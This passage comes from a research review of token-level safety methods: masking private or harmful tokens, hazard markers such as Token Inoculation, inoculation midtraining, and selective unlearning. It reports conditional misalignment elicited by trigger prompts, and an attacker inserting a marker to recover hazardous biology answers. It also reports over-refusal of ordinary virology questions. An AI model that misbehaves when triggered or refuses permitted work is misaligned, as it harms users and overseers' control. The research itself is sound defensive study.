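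In the closest match, a smaller test, Li and colleagues mixed ordinary data with harmless-looking examples, some already known to weaken safety. TOSS beat SEAL on usefulness, by 60.57% to 52.38%. On safety, TOSS led by about six points on the Anthropic prompts, but the two were almost level on HEx-PHI, at 55.75% and 55.57%. When the data looks harmless, masking tokens seems to help mainly by preserving useful text, and a better example-level method might match it on safety.

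DataShield beat SEAL in Zhang and colleagues' filtering test, with 6.2% harmful answers against 10.0% on Alpaca and 40.7% against 48.3% on Dolly. But SEAL is an unreliable basis for comparing DataShield with TOSS across papers. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples SEAL ranked riskiest gave exactly the same rates of harmful answers as fine-tuning on the 1,000 SEAL ranked safest, which looks like a reporting error. Only a test of TOSS and DataShield on the same data would settle which is better.

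### Passwords and account numbers in code

Private information is easier to handle with small units, because the sensitive part is often a short string in an otherwise useful example. A program may contain a customer's account number on one line and a good solution to a common problem on the others. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a way to find such strings without training a classifier.

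Their method runs a public model that has never seen the private data over the text. Random passwords are harder for this model to predict than common code. In the main test, the method averages the loss over every run of four tokens and masks a token if the average exceeds a threshold in all four runs that contain it. It also masks exact repeats of a selected string, since the model being trained could learn the string from a single unmasked copy.

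Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on 11,250 synthetic chats about a coding library too new for the model to know. They planted 100 private values, including usernames, file paths, account numbers and recovery passwords, in 10,000 of the chats. They then tested whether an attacker who knew roughly the first three quarters of a value could get the model to complete it within 128 attempts, counting near matches as successes.

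The researchers treated the same selected tokens in several ways. The table gives the share of private values they extracted and the share of coding tasks the model solved in at least one of five attempts. The first two rows are averages over three training runs, and the others come from one run each.

| Treatment of selected tokens | Private values extracted | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
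| None | 66.3% | 60.6% |
| Mask their loss | 2.3% | 66.9% |
| Block attention to them | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| Mask their loss and block attention | 4.0% | 67.7% |
| Drop every chat that contains one | 2.0% | 28.0% |

Masking gave almost the same privacy as dropping whole chats, but the model trained only on the remaining chats solved less than half as many tasks as the model trained with masking. Dropping left only 293 chats, and the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model went through these chats about 77 times instead of twice. Overfitting may explain part of the difference in tasks solved.

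The small number of remaining chats also shows how a large unit multiplies false positives. Of the 1,250 chats with no private values, the filter must have dropped at least 957 because of a false alarm somewhere in the text. When Tyagi and colleagues masked the same selection, they lost an average of about 13 tokens per chat, including the private ones.

Some private features are habits rather than short strings. In a second dataset, each of ten synthetic users had a harmless coding habit, such as adding unnecessary brackets. At a lenient threshold, masking reduced the share of tasks in which the model reproduced a habit from 23.6% to 1.3% without reducing the number of tasks solved. A stricter threshold lowered that share only slightly further, to 0.8%, but reduced the share of tasks solved from 38% to 21%. These habits are scattered through the code, so masking the last traces of them also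 masks much more of the useful text.

The method also relies on private text being more surprising than the text around it. This is often true in code but much less so in prose, where a name or an address can look ordinary. On a benchmark covering 82 types of personal information, the method had an F1 score of 0.28, compared with 0.79 for a classifier fine-tuned for the task.

Blocking attention as well as masking the loss brought no clear benefit in the extraction test, probably because a random password barely helps predict the code after it. But a customer's medical condition could affect much of what comes later in a conversation. The model might then learn about the condition from the unmasked text, so Tyagi and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

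## Marking harmful sentences in the input

A developer can mark a harmful token in the input and keep the loss on it, instead of masking the loss. Yuan and colleagues measured how much harm such a token does as a target and as context, then tried both methods on the same tokens.

### Wrong words as targets and as context

They trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) from scratch on 9 billion tokens of web text and replaced about one token in ten with a wrong one. In one run the wrong tokens appeared only as prediction targets, in another only in the context, and in a third in both. They defined damage as the increase in loss on clean held-out text, compared with a model trained on clean text.

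Some of the wrong tokens were random replacements, which could be anything in the vocabulary. The others were predictable replacements, which a small language model had ranked between 10th and 50th most likely, given the text before them. In the sentence "The nurse opened the window to let in some air", a random replacement for "window" might be "hexagon" and a predictable one might be "letter". A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 55. The loss was 6.6 (1 in 700) on predictable replacements and 17.4 (1 in 36 million) on random ones.

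When the wrong tokens served as both targets and context, predictable and random errors did similar damage. Predictable errors did less damage than random ones when they served only as targets, but more when they served only as context. Across 19,531 held-out passages, the context-only model did worse than the target-only model on 95.1% with predictable errors, but better on 99.6% with random errors.

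The reversal also appeared in SmolLM2 models trained from scratch, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and in Qwen3 models that were already pretrained. It persisted with ten times as much training text. Replacing 3% of tokens instead of 10% made the differences smaller but did not change their direction.

A likely explanation is that a model can learn to discount "hexagon", which is obviously out of place, but "letter" looks like ordinary text, so the model learns that people open letters to let in air. In a further experiment that supports this, Yuan and colleagues chose replacements that fitted the preceding text well or badly and, separately, the following text well or badly. When the replacement was a target, a better fit with the preceding text always reduced the damage. When it was context, a better fit with the preceding text reduced the damage slightly if the replacement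 also fitted the following text, and increased it if not.

A developer who replaces a hazardous passage with harmless text written by a model may make the human text that follows harder to predict. Yuan and colleagues had a model continue human text for 32 tokens and then resumed the original. The model's most predictable continuations raised the loss on the next human token by 9.6, compared with 6.4 for random tokens, because the model had written them without knowing what came next. But training on such passages, both as input and as prediction targets, raised held-out loss by only 0.009 to 0.018, less than random tokens did. Rewriting the whole document would avoid the join between model and human text.

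### A mask and a flag at the same positions

Yuan and colleagues then asked what a developer should do after finding the bad tokens. They gave the training program the exact positions of all the predictable errors, so labelling mistakes could not affect the result. One model trained with the loss masked at those positions. Another kept every loss term but received a flag with each token:

input for token x_t = embedding of x_t + 0.5 × r

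An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The vector r has one learned value for reliable tokens and another for unreliable ones. The model predicts a token before reading it, so a token's flag can affect only the predictions of later tokens. In testing, every token carried the reliable flag.

Masking recovered none of the damage. The masked GPT-2 model was 13% further from the clean model than the one trained on the errors with no intervention, and the masked SmolLM2 model did no better or worse than its counterpart. The flag recovered 39% of the damage for GPT-2 and 41% for SmolLM2. Flags at random positions recovered nothing, so the benefit depended on flagging the actual errors. These runs were shorter than the main experiment, at about 1 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 3 billion for SmolLM2. Masking also removed about a tenth of all prediction targets,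 which may partly explain its poor result.

These findings concern corrupted text, and they apply only partly to hazardous knowledge. A hazardous sentence is usually correct and fits the text after it, whereas the reversal appeared only when the replacement did not fit. The goals also differ, since Yuan and colleagues wanted the model to predict clean text well despite the errors, while a safety developer wants it to be unable or unwilling to produce certain text. A flag does not stop the model from learning the flagged words, because their loss still counts in full. The result does show that a mark in the input can change how a model uses text when masking the same tokens cannot.

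### Tags for unwanted text in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had already used marks of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored every training sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" control token in front of it, then started the trained model's output with the "good" token. In a model with 124 million parameters, this cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

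Korbak and colleagues compared tagging sentences with dropping the worst documents and with several other training objectives. Tagging gave the best trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. On a coding task, where the unwanted text was code that broke a style guide, document filtering reduced violations more than tagging did. They also report that tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, which is direct evidence for the smaller unit, though only in a very small model.

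A document-level mark can still be useful, and it takes much less work because it needs no classifier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) marked each page with its web address. When the prompt began with Wikipedia's address, the model trained this way produced significantly less toxic output than an ordinary model given the same prompt.

Maini and colleagues, who rewrote unsafe web pages, also tagged unsafe text while pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They inserted a warning token at a random 5% of positions in each unsafe segment, and the model learned to predict it. At each step of generation, the program considered several possible continuations and discarded the half that the model predicted were most likely to lead to the warning.

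They then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems, after which about 8% of harmful requests succeeded. The figure was about 30% when the tags had appeared only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining. But these models probably differed in more than the timing of the tags. Even without tags, the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons in the pretraining data had lowered the success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. Restricting the data to the safest pages instead raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because the model then had no examples of how to respond to harmful text.

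### Token Inoculation

These tags were meant to control toxic or harmful output. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) applied the idea to hazardous knowledge, using a method called Token Inoculation. It builds on inoculation prompting, which fine-tunes a model on flawed data with prompts that openly ask for the unwanted behaviour. The model tends to associate the behaviour with the request, so it shows the behaviour less once the developer removes the request.

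Token Inoculation replaces the request with a new special token and trains a finished chat model in two further stages. The first is continued pretraining on 5,000 papers from WMDP's biology forget domain and 10,000 encyclopedia documents. The special token goes immediately before each hazardous sentence in the papers. The model learns to predict these sentences as usual, but the loss on the special token is masked.

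The second stage is fine-tuning on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions generated from the papers, with the marker just before the correct answer. For 500 of these questions, the training data also includes a version with no marker and a refusal instead of the answer. Another 7,089 examples of ordinary chat, common sense and school science help preserve general ability. In normal use the marker is absent, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

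To decide which sentences are hazardous, Lee and colleagues collected sentences containing terms for laboratory manipulation, such as "plasmid" and "gain-of-function", and others containing clinical terms, such as "patient" and "mortality". They converted the sentences to vectors, averaged each group, and took the direction from the clinical average to the manipulation average. A sentence's hazard score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the cosine similarity between its vector and this direction. At the main threshold of 0.15, they marked 40.5% of the sentences in the papers.

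The score measures whether a sentence sounds like laboratory work, which is a loose proxy for danger. In a sample document about Epstein-Barr virus, one marked sentence merely lists the immune cells that control the infection. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a better score is needed.

### Results against unlearning and refusal training

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Plain refusal training used the same ordinary examples and refusals as Token Inoculation, but no hazardous answers. The multiple-choice columns in the table average three runs. The other columns come from a single run in which the models wrote their own answers. Lee and colleagues retrained the two refusal-based models for this format before that run. "Usable hazard" is the share of answers to hazardous questions in which at least one of three judge models found potentially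 useful details such as quantities or procedures.

| Method | Hazardous questions correct (multiple choice) | MMLU average (multiple choice) | Hazardous questions refused (written) | Usable hazard (written) | Virology correct (written) | Virology refused (written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
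| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

Plain refusal training gave the lowest hazard but made the model refuse far too much. In the multiple-choice test, it refused 97 of MMLU's 166 virology questions, compared with 33 (a fifth) for Token Inoculation. Virologists would still find the Token Inoculation model frustrating, since these are ordinary exam questions and its refusal rate rose to 30% for written answers.

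Token Inoculation's advantage over RMU is harder to judge from the multiple-choice scores, because a model that refuses to answer scores zero while one that guesses scores 25%. RMU's 22.9% is therefore about what a model with no knowledge of the subject would score. Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy removed and the share of virology accuracy kept. A perfect unlearning method, which left the model guessing on hazardous questions and kept all its virology accuracy, would score only 0.81. Token Inoculation scored 0.831 and RMU 0.688, so RMU fell well short of what unlearning could achieve, but the combined score gives an advantage to methods that make the model refuse.

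Written answers give a fairer comparison, since guessing rarely helps. RMU's model almost never refused and was wrong 91% of the time, but a wrong answer can still contain real laboratory details. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were most dangerous, the judges found usable hazardous information in 38.7% of RMU's answers and 8.5% of Token Inoculation's.

Token Inoculation also had the highest combined score on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and two smaller Qwen models. However, safety varied across these models. Llama still answered 30.2% of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, and its MMLU average fell from 71.9% to 56.2%.

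### How many sentences to mark

Lee and colleagues varied the hazard threshold to see how the share of marked sentences affected the balance between safety and usefulness. The combined score was 0.701 with no sentences marked in the first stage, peaked at 0.831 with 40.5% marked, and fell again as the share approached 86%. Marking too few sentences left the model answering more hazardous questions, and marking too many reduced its accuracy in virology.

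Marking 86% of the sentences is close to marking whole documents, so this is some evidence that a smaller unit preserves more of the neighbouring subject. But the best threshold varied, and for written answers the score peaked when about 64.5% of sentences were marked. In both formats, the best threshold roughly matched the hazard scores of the questions used in fine-tuning. A developer apparently needs the marker to cover the same range of material in both stages, and changing what counts as hazardous would mean marking the data and training the model again.

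The first stage mattered mainly for safety. Fine-tuning alone, without marked sentences, reduced accuracy on hazardous questions to 36.9%, compared with 17.9% for the full method. Virology accuracy was about two points higher with fine-tuning alone.

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it retains knowledge of the material it must refuse. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the marked fine-tuning examples from 30% to 100%. They measured selectivity as 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate on MMLU questions to the refusal rate on hazardous ones, so a model that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs, but the experimenters controlled that knowledge only indirectly.

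The result fits Rathi and Radford's finding that token-filtered models were poor at telling medical subfields apart. A developer who keeps the knowledge in the model can try to make finer distinctions.

### Inoculation Midtraining

A marker can also cover a whole conversation. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used one to contain bad behaviour, such as reckless medical advice, that a model picks up in later training. Before that training, they taught the model a new token that names a "quarantine" mode. They did this by training a base model with 120 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents describe AI systems that behave badly in quarantine mode and normally outside it.

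After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice. The system prompt, an instruction at the start of each conversation, put the model in quarantine mode. When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the special documents. On broader tests of bad behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model still learned harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German.

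O'Brien, Young and colleagues masked the loss on the marker, as Lee and colleagues did. To measure the effect, they trained another model in the same way but without masking the marker at any stage. The masked model was markedly safer when the marker was absent, and slightly more capable. The researchers don't know why masking helped. Perhaps a model that learns to predict the marker also learns to expect quarantine mode when the marker is absent. Masking doesn't suit every tagging method, though. Maini and colleagues had to keep the loss on their warning token because their steering method relied on the model's predictions of it.

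The results depended on the details of training. The same recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. In a separate series of models, increasing the special documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised the rate of risky advice from 26% to 38%. O'Brien, Young and colleagues suspect that more examples make the bad behaviour more prominent to the model than the condition attached to it. Documents about an AI that, in quarantine mode, mentions baking at every opportunity also reduced misbehaviour, though less than documents about unsafe behaviour. Some of the protection therefore comes from simply having a separate marked context.

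Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, led to less risky advice than midtraining and about the same amount of broader misbehaviour, so the results do not yet justify the extra work of midtraining.

### Prompts that resemble the marker

Some prompts without the invented token also raised the rate of risky advice, although the token was meant to make the boundary sharper because no ordinary prompt would contain it. Telling the model in plain English that it was "in quarantine mode" raised the rate from 21% to 51%. The word "simulation" raised it to 43% and "sandbox" to 38%. None of these prompts had any effect before the risky-advice training.

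Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. One experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used training data that could lead a model to identify as Hitler. The inoculated models never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did about 90% of the time when given the inoculation prompt or a close paraphrase. In a version with a different inoculation prompt, the apparently benign instruction "Adopt a HHH LLM character" (helpful, honest and harmless) significantly increased misaligned answers.

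Developers can't test every possible prompt, but the model's internal state may help them find the risky ones. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour also put the model in a state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did.

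Marking examples more selectively also reduces the leakage. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used data in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French text written in capitals. Inoculation prompting normally puts the same request before every example. They put it only before the mixed examples, gave the clean 5% a variety of ordinary prompts, and repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of training. The unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six setups, and on average the models retained more of the wanted trait.

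Leaving harmful examples unmarked substantially increased leakage, because the model saw the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts. Marking clean examples by mistake made little difference, so marking may suit a developer whose classifier raises many false alarms. In Token Inoculation, however, marking too many sentences caused refusals to spread to ordinary virology.

### Who can insert the marker

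Token Inoculation keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model's weights. When Lee and colleagues inserted the marker at the start of the model's reply, Qwen2.5-14B answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, slightly more than before any of their training, and refused none. The method therefore assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers and controls every token the model reads. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and exclude attackers who have the weights.

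Within those limits, the control held up in testing. Typing the marker into a question raised the model's refusal rate slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%, because the model had learned to respond to the marker only at the start of its own reply. A service that lets customers write the opening words of a reply would have to block the marker there, and should probably remove it from questions too, since typing it made the Llama model refuse 99.2% of general-knowledge questions.

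The provider could also insert the marker for vetted biologists, which would give them the full model without training a second one. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested a stricter version of this lock, in which the unwanted trait should appear only with both the inoculation prompt and a password. The trait appeared much less with wrong or altered passwords than with the correct one, but it did not disappear.

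Filtering addresses a different attacker, one who has the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model protected by Token Inoculation, or steals the weights of a private one, can insert the marker without any training. With a filtered model, the attacker must first teach it the missing material, which long fine-tuning did only partly in *Deep Ignorance*. Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the model's output, so their assumptions also exclude services that let customers fine-tune the model. Maini and colleagues' results give some reason for concern about such services, because tags introduced only in fine-tuning gave little protection after training on harmless mathematics.

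Marking has an advantage over filtering for a company that keeps its weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, because the model can recognise a hazardous question and still answer most harmless questions on related topics. Unlike a filtered model, it might also decline to use hazardous text pasted into the prompt, though Lee and colleagues did not test this. They also leave open whether marking would work better from the start of pretraining, when the model first acquires the knowledge. They suggest combining marking with defences that act on the weights before any open release.

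## Unlearning selected tokens instead of whole answers

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, whereas marking leaves it there. Developers also want unlearning for private and copyrighted text, because retraining from scratch after every deletion request would cost far too much. The usual methods train against a whole passage or answer, but several groups have tried training against only the tokens that carry the unwanted fact.

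### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. For a question x and an answer y that the model should forget, it minimises

gradient ascent loss = log P(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

This is the weighted loss from the first section with every weight set to −1. It has no lower bound, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero, and long runs can severely damage the model. Developers therefore usually add the ordinary loss on text from the retain domain, a combination called gradient difference.

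*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a loss that does have a floor. Preference training normally uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the rejected one, and compares its probability P under the current model with its probability P_ref under a frozen copy of the original:

NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(P / P_ref))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often set to 0.1. The gradient is the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is P / P_ref. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes less probable. Every token in the answer shares the same multiplier, so the unit of intervention is still the whole answer.

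### Why ordinary words suffer

Suppose a model has memorised the sentence "Ilse Maren was born in the coastal town of Skagen", about an invented author. If each word is one token, the sentence has ten tokens, and only "Skagen" gives her birthplace. If the model assigns each token a probability of 0.95, lowering the probability of either "Skagen" or "in" to 0.01 reduces the gradient ascent loss by 4.6, so training pushes equally hard on both. But "was born in" also appears in the biographies the developer wants to keep.

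NPO limits this damage, but the shared multiplier can also slow the unlearning of the fact. If the probabilities of four of the ordinary words have each fallen from 0.95 to 0.01 and β is 0.1, the multiplier drops to 0.28, so "Skagen" gets little more than a quarter of the original pressure even if the model still predicts it as confidently as before.

### Four ways to find the tokens

*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) introduces Selective Unlearning, which compares the predictions of two assistant models trained on different parts of the data and selects the tokens where the gap exceeds a threshold. One assistant might have trained on everything and the other only on the text to be kept. The first would give "Skagen" a probability of perhaps 0.95 and the second 0.001, while both would give "in" a high probability after "born". The assistants can be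 large language models or simple tables of which words tend to follow which, the largest of which is 20 megabytes. The loss covers five tokens around each selected one to include whole phrases, so the unit of intervention is really a short span.

A language model can also read the answer and mark the words to unlearn. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT list the words that directly answer each question. For long books, they used DistilBERT, a small model that predicts hidden words from the words around them. They treated the words it predicted correctly as general and the rest as unwanted.

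In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) mask the nouns in the question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. If the probability of "Skagen" drops from 0.95 to 0.001 once "Ilse Maren" is masked, its log-probability changes by 6.9. They combine this change with a smaller contribution from the model's uncertainty about each token, and unlearn the top 20% of tokens. They describe the method as comparing predictions with and without access to the forget set, the text the model is supposed to forget, but they don't train a model without that text. An answer that repeats the masked name would give the model back the information the mask removed, which should weaken the signal.

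Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, start instead from the retain objective, asking whether some model could assign a token a low probability and still predict the retained text as well as possible. A model probably could for "Skagen", but not for "in" after "born", so forgetting that "in" conflicts with the retain objective. They prove that minimising the forgetting and retaining losses together, over the model's parameters and the choice of tokens, selects only fact-bearing tokens. The proof assumes that fact-bearing tokens separate cleanly from the rest and that the developer doesn't ask for more tokens than carry facts.

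Checking every token this way would require a full optimisation per token, so the method, ATWU, computes each token's weight from the model's internal representation with a single linear formula. It updates that formula once for every five updates of the model. A penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen level, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid conflict would be to forget nothing.

How well this criterion works depends on the retained text. For example, if no retained document mentions Skagen, a real town in Denmark, the method detects no conflict in making the model worse at writing about Skagen in general.

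### Results against whole-answer unlearning

All four papers use TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, try to make it forget some of the authors, and can then compare it with a model never trained on those authors. The largest standard task, forget10, removes 20 authors and 400 pairs. WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test from earlier sections, is closer to the safety problem because models learn the knowledge it tests in pretraining, and the text to be unlearned is a set of documents with no short answers to select.

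Zhou and colleagues ran the same losses on whole answers and on selected words. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on the task of forgetting 5% of the authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model never trained on those authors. A value near 0 means the test easily distinguishes their outputs. Utility was 0.76 before unlearning.

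| Method | Forget quality, whole answers | Forget quality, selected words | Utility, whole answers | Utility, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Gradient ascent with retain text | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| NPO with retain text | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Selection helped or made no difference in every row, but NPO on its own still lost most of the model's utility. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues tracked the loss on the general words. It rose during unlearning even though the training didn't target those words directly. The tokens share parameters, so training against "Skagen" also affects "town of".

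In response, they trained the model normally on the general words of the same answers and replaced NPO with a loss that lowers only the raw score of each unwanted word. A word's probability can also fall because the scores of all the other words rise, which distorts everything else the model might say. With both changes, forget quality stayed at 0.96 and utility rose to 0.67. In the weighted loss, the general words now have positive weights, whereas selection alone would have given them zero.

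Results were more mixed with a second model, Llama-3.2-3B. Restricting NPO to selected words cut its forget quality from 0.63 to 0.02 and left utility near zero. With retain text added, selection raised forget quality from 0.22 to 0.71 but lowered utility from 0.60 to 0.44.

Wan and colleagues add selection to gradient ascent with retain text, so the fair baseline for their results is that method without selection. On forget10, both versions almost entirely stopped the model from reproducing the forgotten answers. The score for preferring correct answers about the retained authors rose from 0.39 to 0.44 with the word tables as assistants and to 0.48 with large models. But the scores fell for real authors, from 0.75 to 0.72 and 0.67 respectively, and for general facts, from 0.73 to 0.62 and 0.57.

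In a further test on news articles, the method did little to preserve the model's abilities. The model scored 0.55 on retained articles before unlearning, 0.17 after whole-text unlearning, and 0.19 or 0.20 after unlearning only selected tokens. The unlearned models scored between 19% and 26% on MMLU, about what guessing would give. When asked about a forgotten TOFU author, a model unlearned with selected tokens might answer with a row of the letter S, from which the user could at least see that something was missing.

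Wu and Zhou report the most consistent gains, across three models and four unlearning losses. With NPO on Llama-2-7B, selecting tokens lowered the model's score for reproducing answers it was meant to forget from 0.21 to 0.08, and raised its score for answers it was meant to retain from 0.47 to 0.66. On WMDP, accuracy on hazardous biology questions was only 0.1 to 2.1 points lower with selected tokens than with whole passages, while MMLU scores were 0.6 to 4.8 points higher. For hazardous knowledge, selection therefore helped mainly by reducing side effects. Qwen-3-8B still answered at least 40% of the biology questions correctly after every version of unlearning, well above chance.

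Zhou and colleagues doubted that their method would suit WMDP, because they think the knowledge WMDP tests lies in the distribution of many words rather than in particular tokens. Wu and Zhou's small gains on the biology questions are consistent with that view.

### How much would perfect labels gain?

All these selectors make mistakes, so a disappointing result could mean either that the labels were poor or that choosing tokens doesn't help much. Yüce and colleagues separated the two by giving the training program reference labels for every token in forget10. They tried the labels with plain gradient ascent and with a saturated loss, which multiplies each token's term by its probability raised to a power:

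saturated loss = Σ p^β log p

The pressure on a token therefore fades as the token becomes improbable. Unlike NPO's multiplier, this one is separate for each token.

The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B. To measure forgetting, they had a language model score the answers to several paraphrases of each question, with and without a few retained questions and answers in front, and kept the worst case. "Forgotten" is the percentage fall in that score, "retained knowledge lost" is the percentage fall on retained questions, and the net score is the difference between the two. All the runs also trained on retained text.

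| Token weights | Forgetting loss | Forgotten | Retained knowledge lost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole answers) | Gradient ascent | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Selective Unlearning, word tables | Gradient ascent | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
| Learned | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| Reference labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| None (whole answers) | Saturated | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
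| Learned | Saturated | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| Learned | Saturated, weight also in the exponent | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
| Reference labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |

Reference labels alone added 14.7 points to the net score of whole-answer gradient ascent, and the saturated loss alone added 16.7. Together they added 61.4, about twice the sum of the separate gains. With plain gradient ascent, label quality hardly seemed to matter. Wan and colleagues' word tables did as well as the reference labels, and so did the method in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026), which weights tokens by how uncertain the model is about them and scored 39.4.

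A possible reason is that gradient ascent pushes a token's raw score down in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. A token that the model still predicts with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while one that has already fallen to 0.01 gets 0.99. Most of the push therefore goes to facts the model has already lost. If the saturated loss multiplies each push by p (taking β as 1 and holding the multiplier fixed during each update), both tokens get the same push of 0.0099. Even perfect labels of which tokens to unlearn don't determine when to stop pushing them down.

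With the saturated loss, the reference labels improved on whole-answer unlearning by 44.7 points. The best version with learned weights came fairly close, with a gain of 36.6 points, or 82% as much, but it also changed the loss by putting the weight into the exponent so that uncertain tokens receive gentler updates. With the same saturated loss as the reference labels, learned weights achieved only 38% of the gain. They were also far from perfect at ranking tokens. Given one fact-bearing token and one ordinary token from the same answer, they ranked the fact-bearing one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 67% or 68% for the best rival selectors.

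### Does the result hold up?

The reference labels come from Zhou and colleagues, who used ChatGPT to mark the words. Across three runs with the same instructions, any two sets of marked words overlapped by 87% to 91%. The labels are good, but Yüce and colleagues are generous in calling them an oracle. Nobody checked which tokens would be best to unlearn, so 86.2 is not necessarily a ceiling.

Each experiment was also run only once, and an earlier version of the code gave the best learned weights a net score of 66.6 instead of 78.1. A difference of five or ten points could easily be noise, but the 44.7-point gain from the labels is too large to be explained by noise of that size.

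Methods that don't select among tokens pose a more serious challenge. On the same task with Llama-3.1-8B, RMU, which acts on the representation of every token in the forgotten text, had a net score of 85.9, compared with 91.7 for learned weights and 75.6 for the next-best token method. Earlier papers had ranked RMU much lower. Yüce and colleagues attribute the improvement to tuning, particularly the choice of layer, and their search selected layer 4.

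Wu and Zhou applied RMU at layers 14 to 16 of their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In their test with Llama-2-7B, the measure of how much of the retained answers the model could reproduce fell from 0.84 to 0.30. With the tuned version of RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 0.992 to 0.989. The two tests used different models, but part of the apparent advantage of selecting tokens probably came from poorly tuned whole-answer baselines.

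Learned weights can do worse than a whole-answer method when there is little to forget. When Llama-3.2-1B had to forget only two authors, its net score was 29.5 with learned weights and 72.2 with a whole-answer method that trains the model to prefer an alternative answer. There was too little text to learn good weights from. Individual deletion requests are likely to be this small.

Real knowledge was harder to unlearn than facts about invented authors. Yüce and colleagues had the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini forget ten public figures it knew about from pretraining. The net score was 51.9 with the saturated loss on whole passages and 58.7 with learned token weights. The gain was about 7 points, compared with about 30 on TOFU for the 8-billion-parameter model. Even the best method removed 22.7% of the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

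### Paraphrases, indirect questions and leftover clues

Yüce and colleagues test paraphrases thoroughly and include them in their main score. Their benchmark of public figures also includes role-play, reversed questions and questions in other languages. Across all question types, learned weights reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones from 0.68 to 0.05. Plain gradient difference on whole passages also reached 0.05, so selecting tokens made no difference on this measure.

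None of the four papers systematically tests models on questions that require reaching a fact through reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) sorts such questions into six kinds, including chains of facts, aliases and elimination. A model that no longer completes "Ilse Maren was born in" might still correctly answer which country the author of her best-known novel came from, or pick Skagen from a list after ruling out the other towns.

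Token selection could make this problem worse, because it deliberately leaves the rest of the sentence alone. After unlearning "Skagen", the model may still say that Maren came from a coastal town, and if it then names her school, a reader could probably work out which town. Zhou and colleagues told ChatGPT to mark an author's name only when the question asked for it, which protects the name in answers to those questions but not in others. In the training experiments on fictitious authors described earlier, masking the names still let the model learn facts about people it seldom named.

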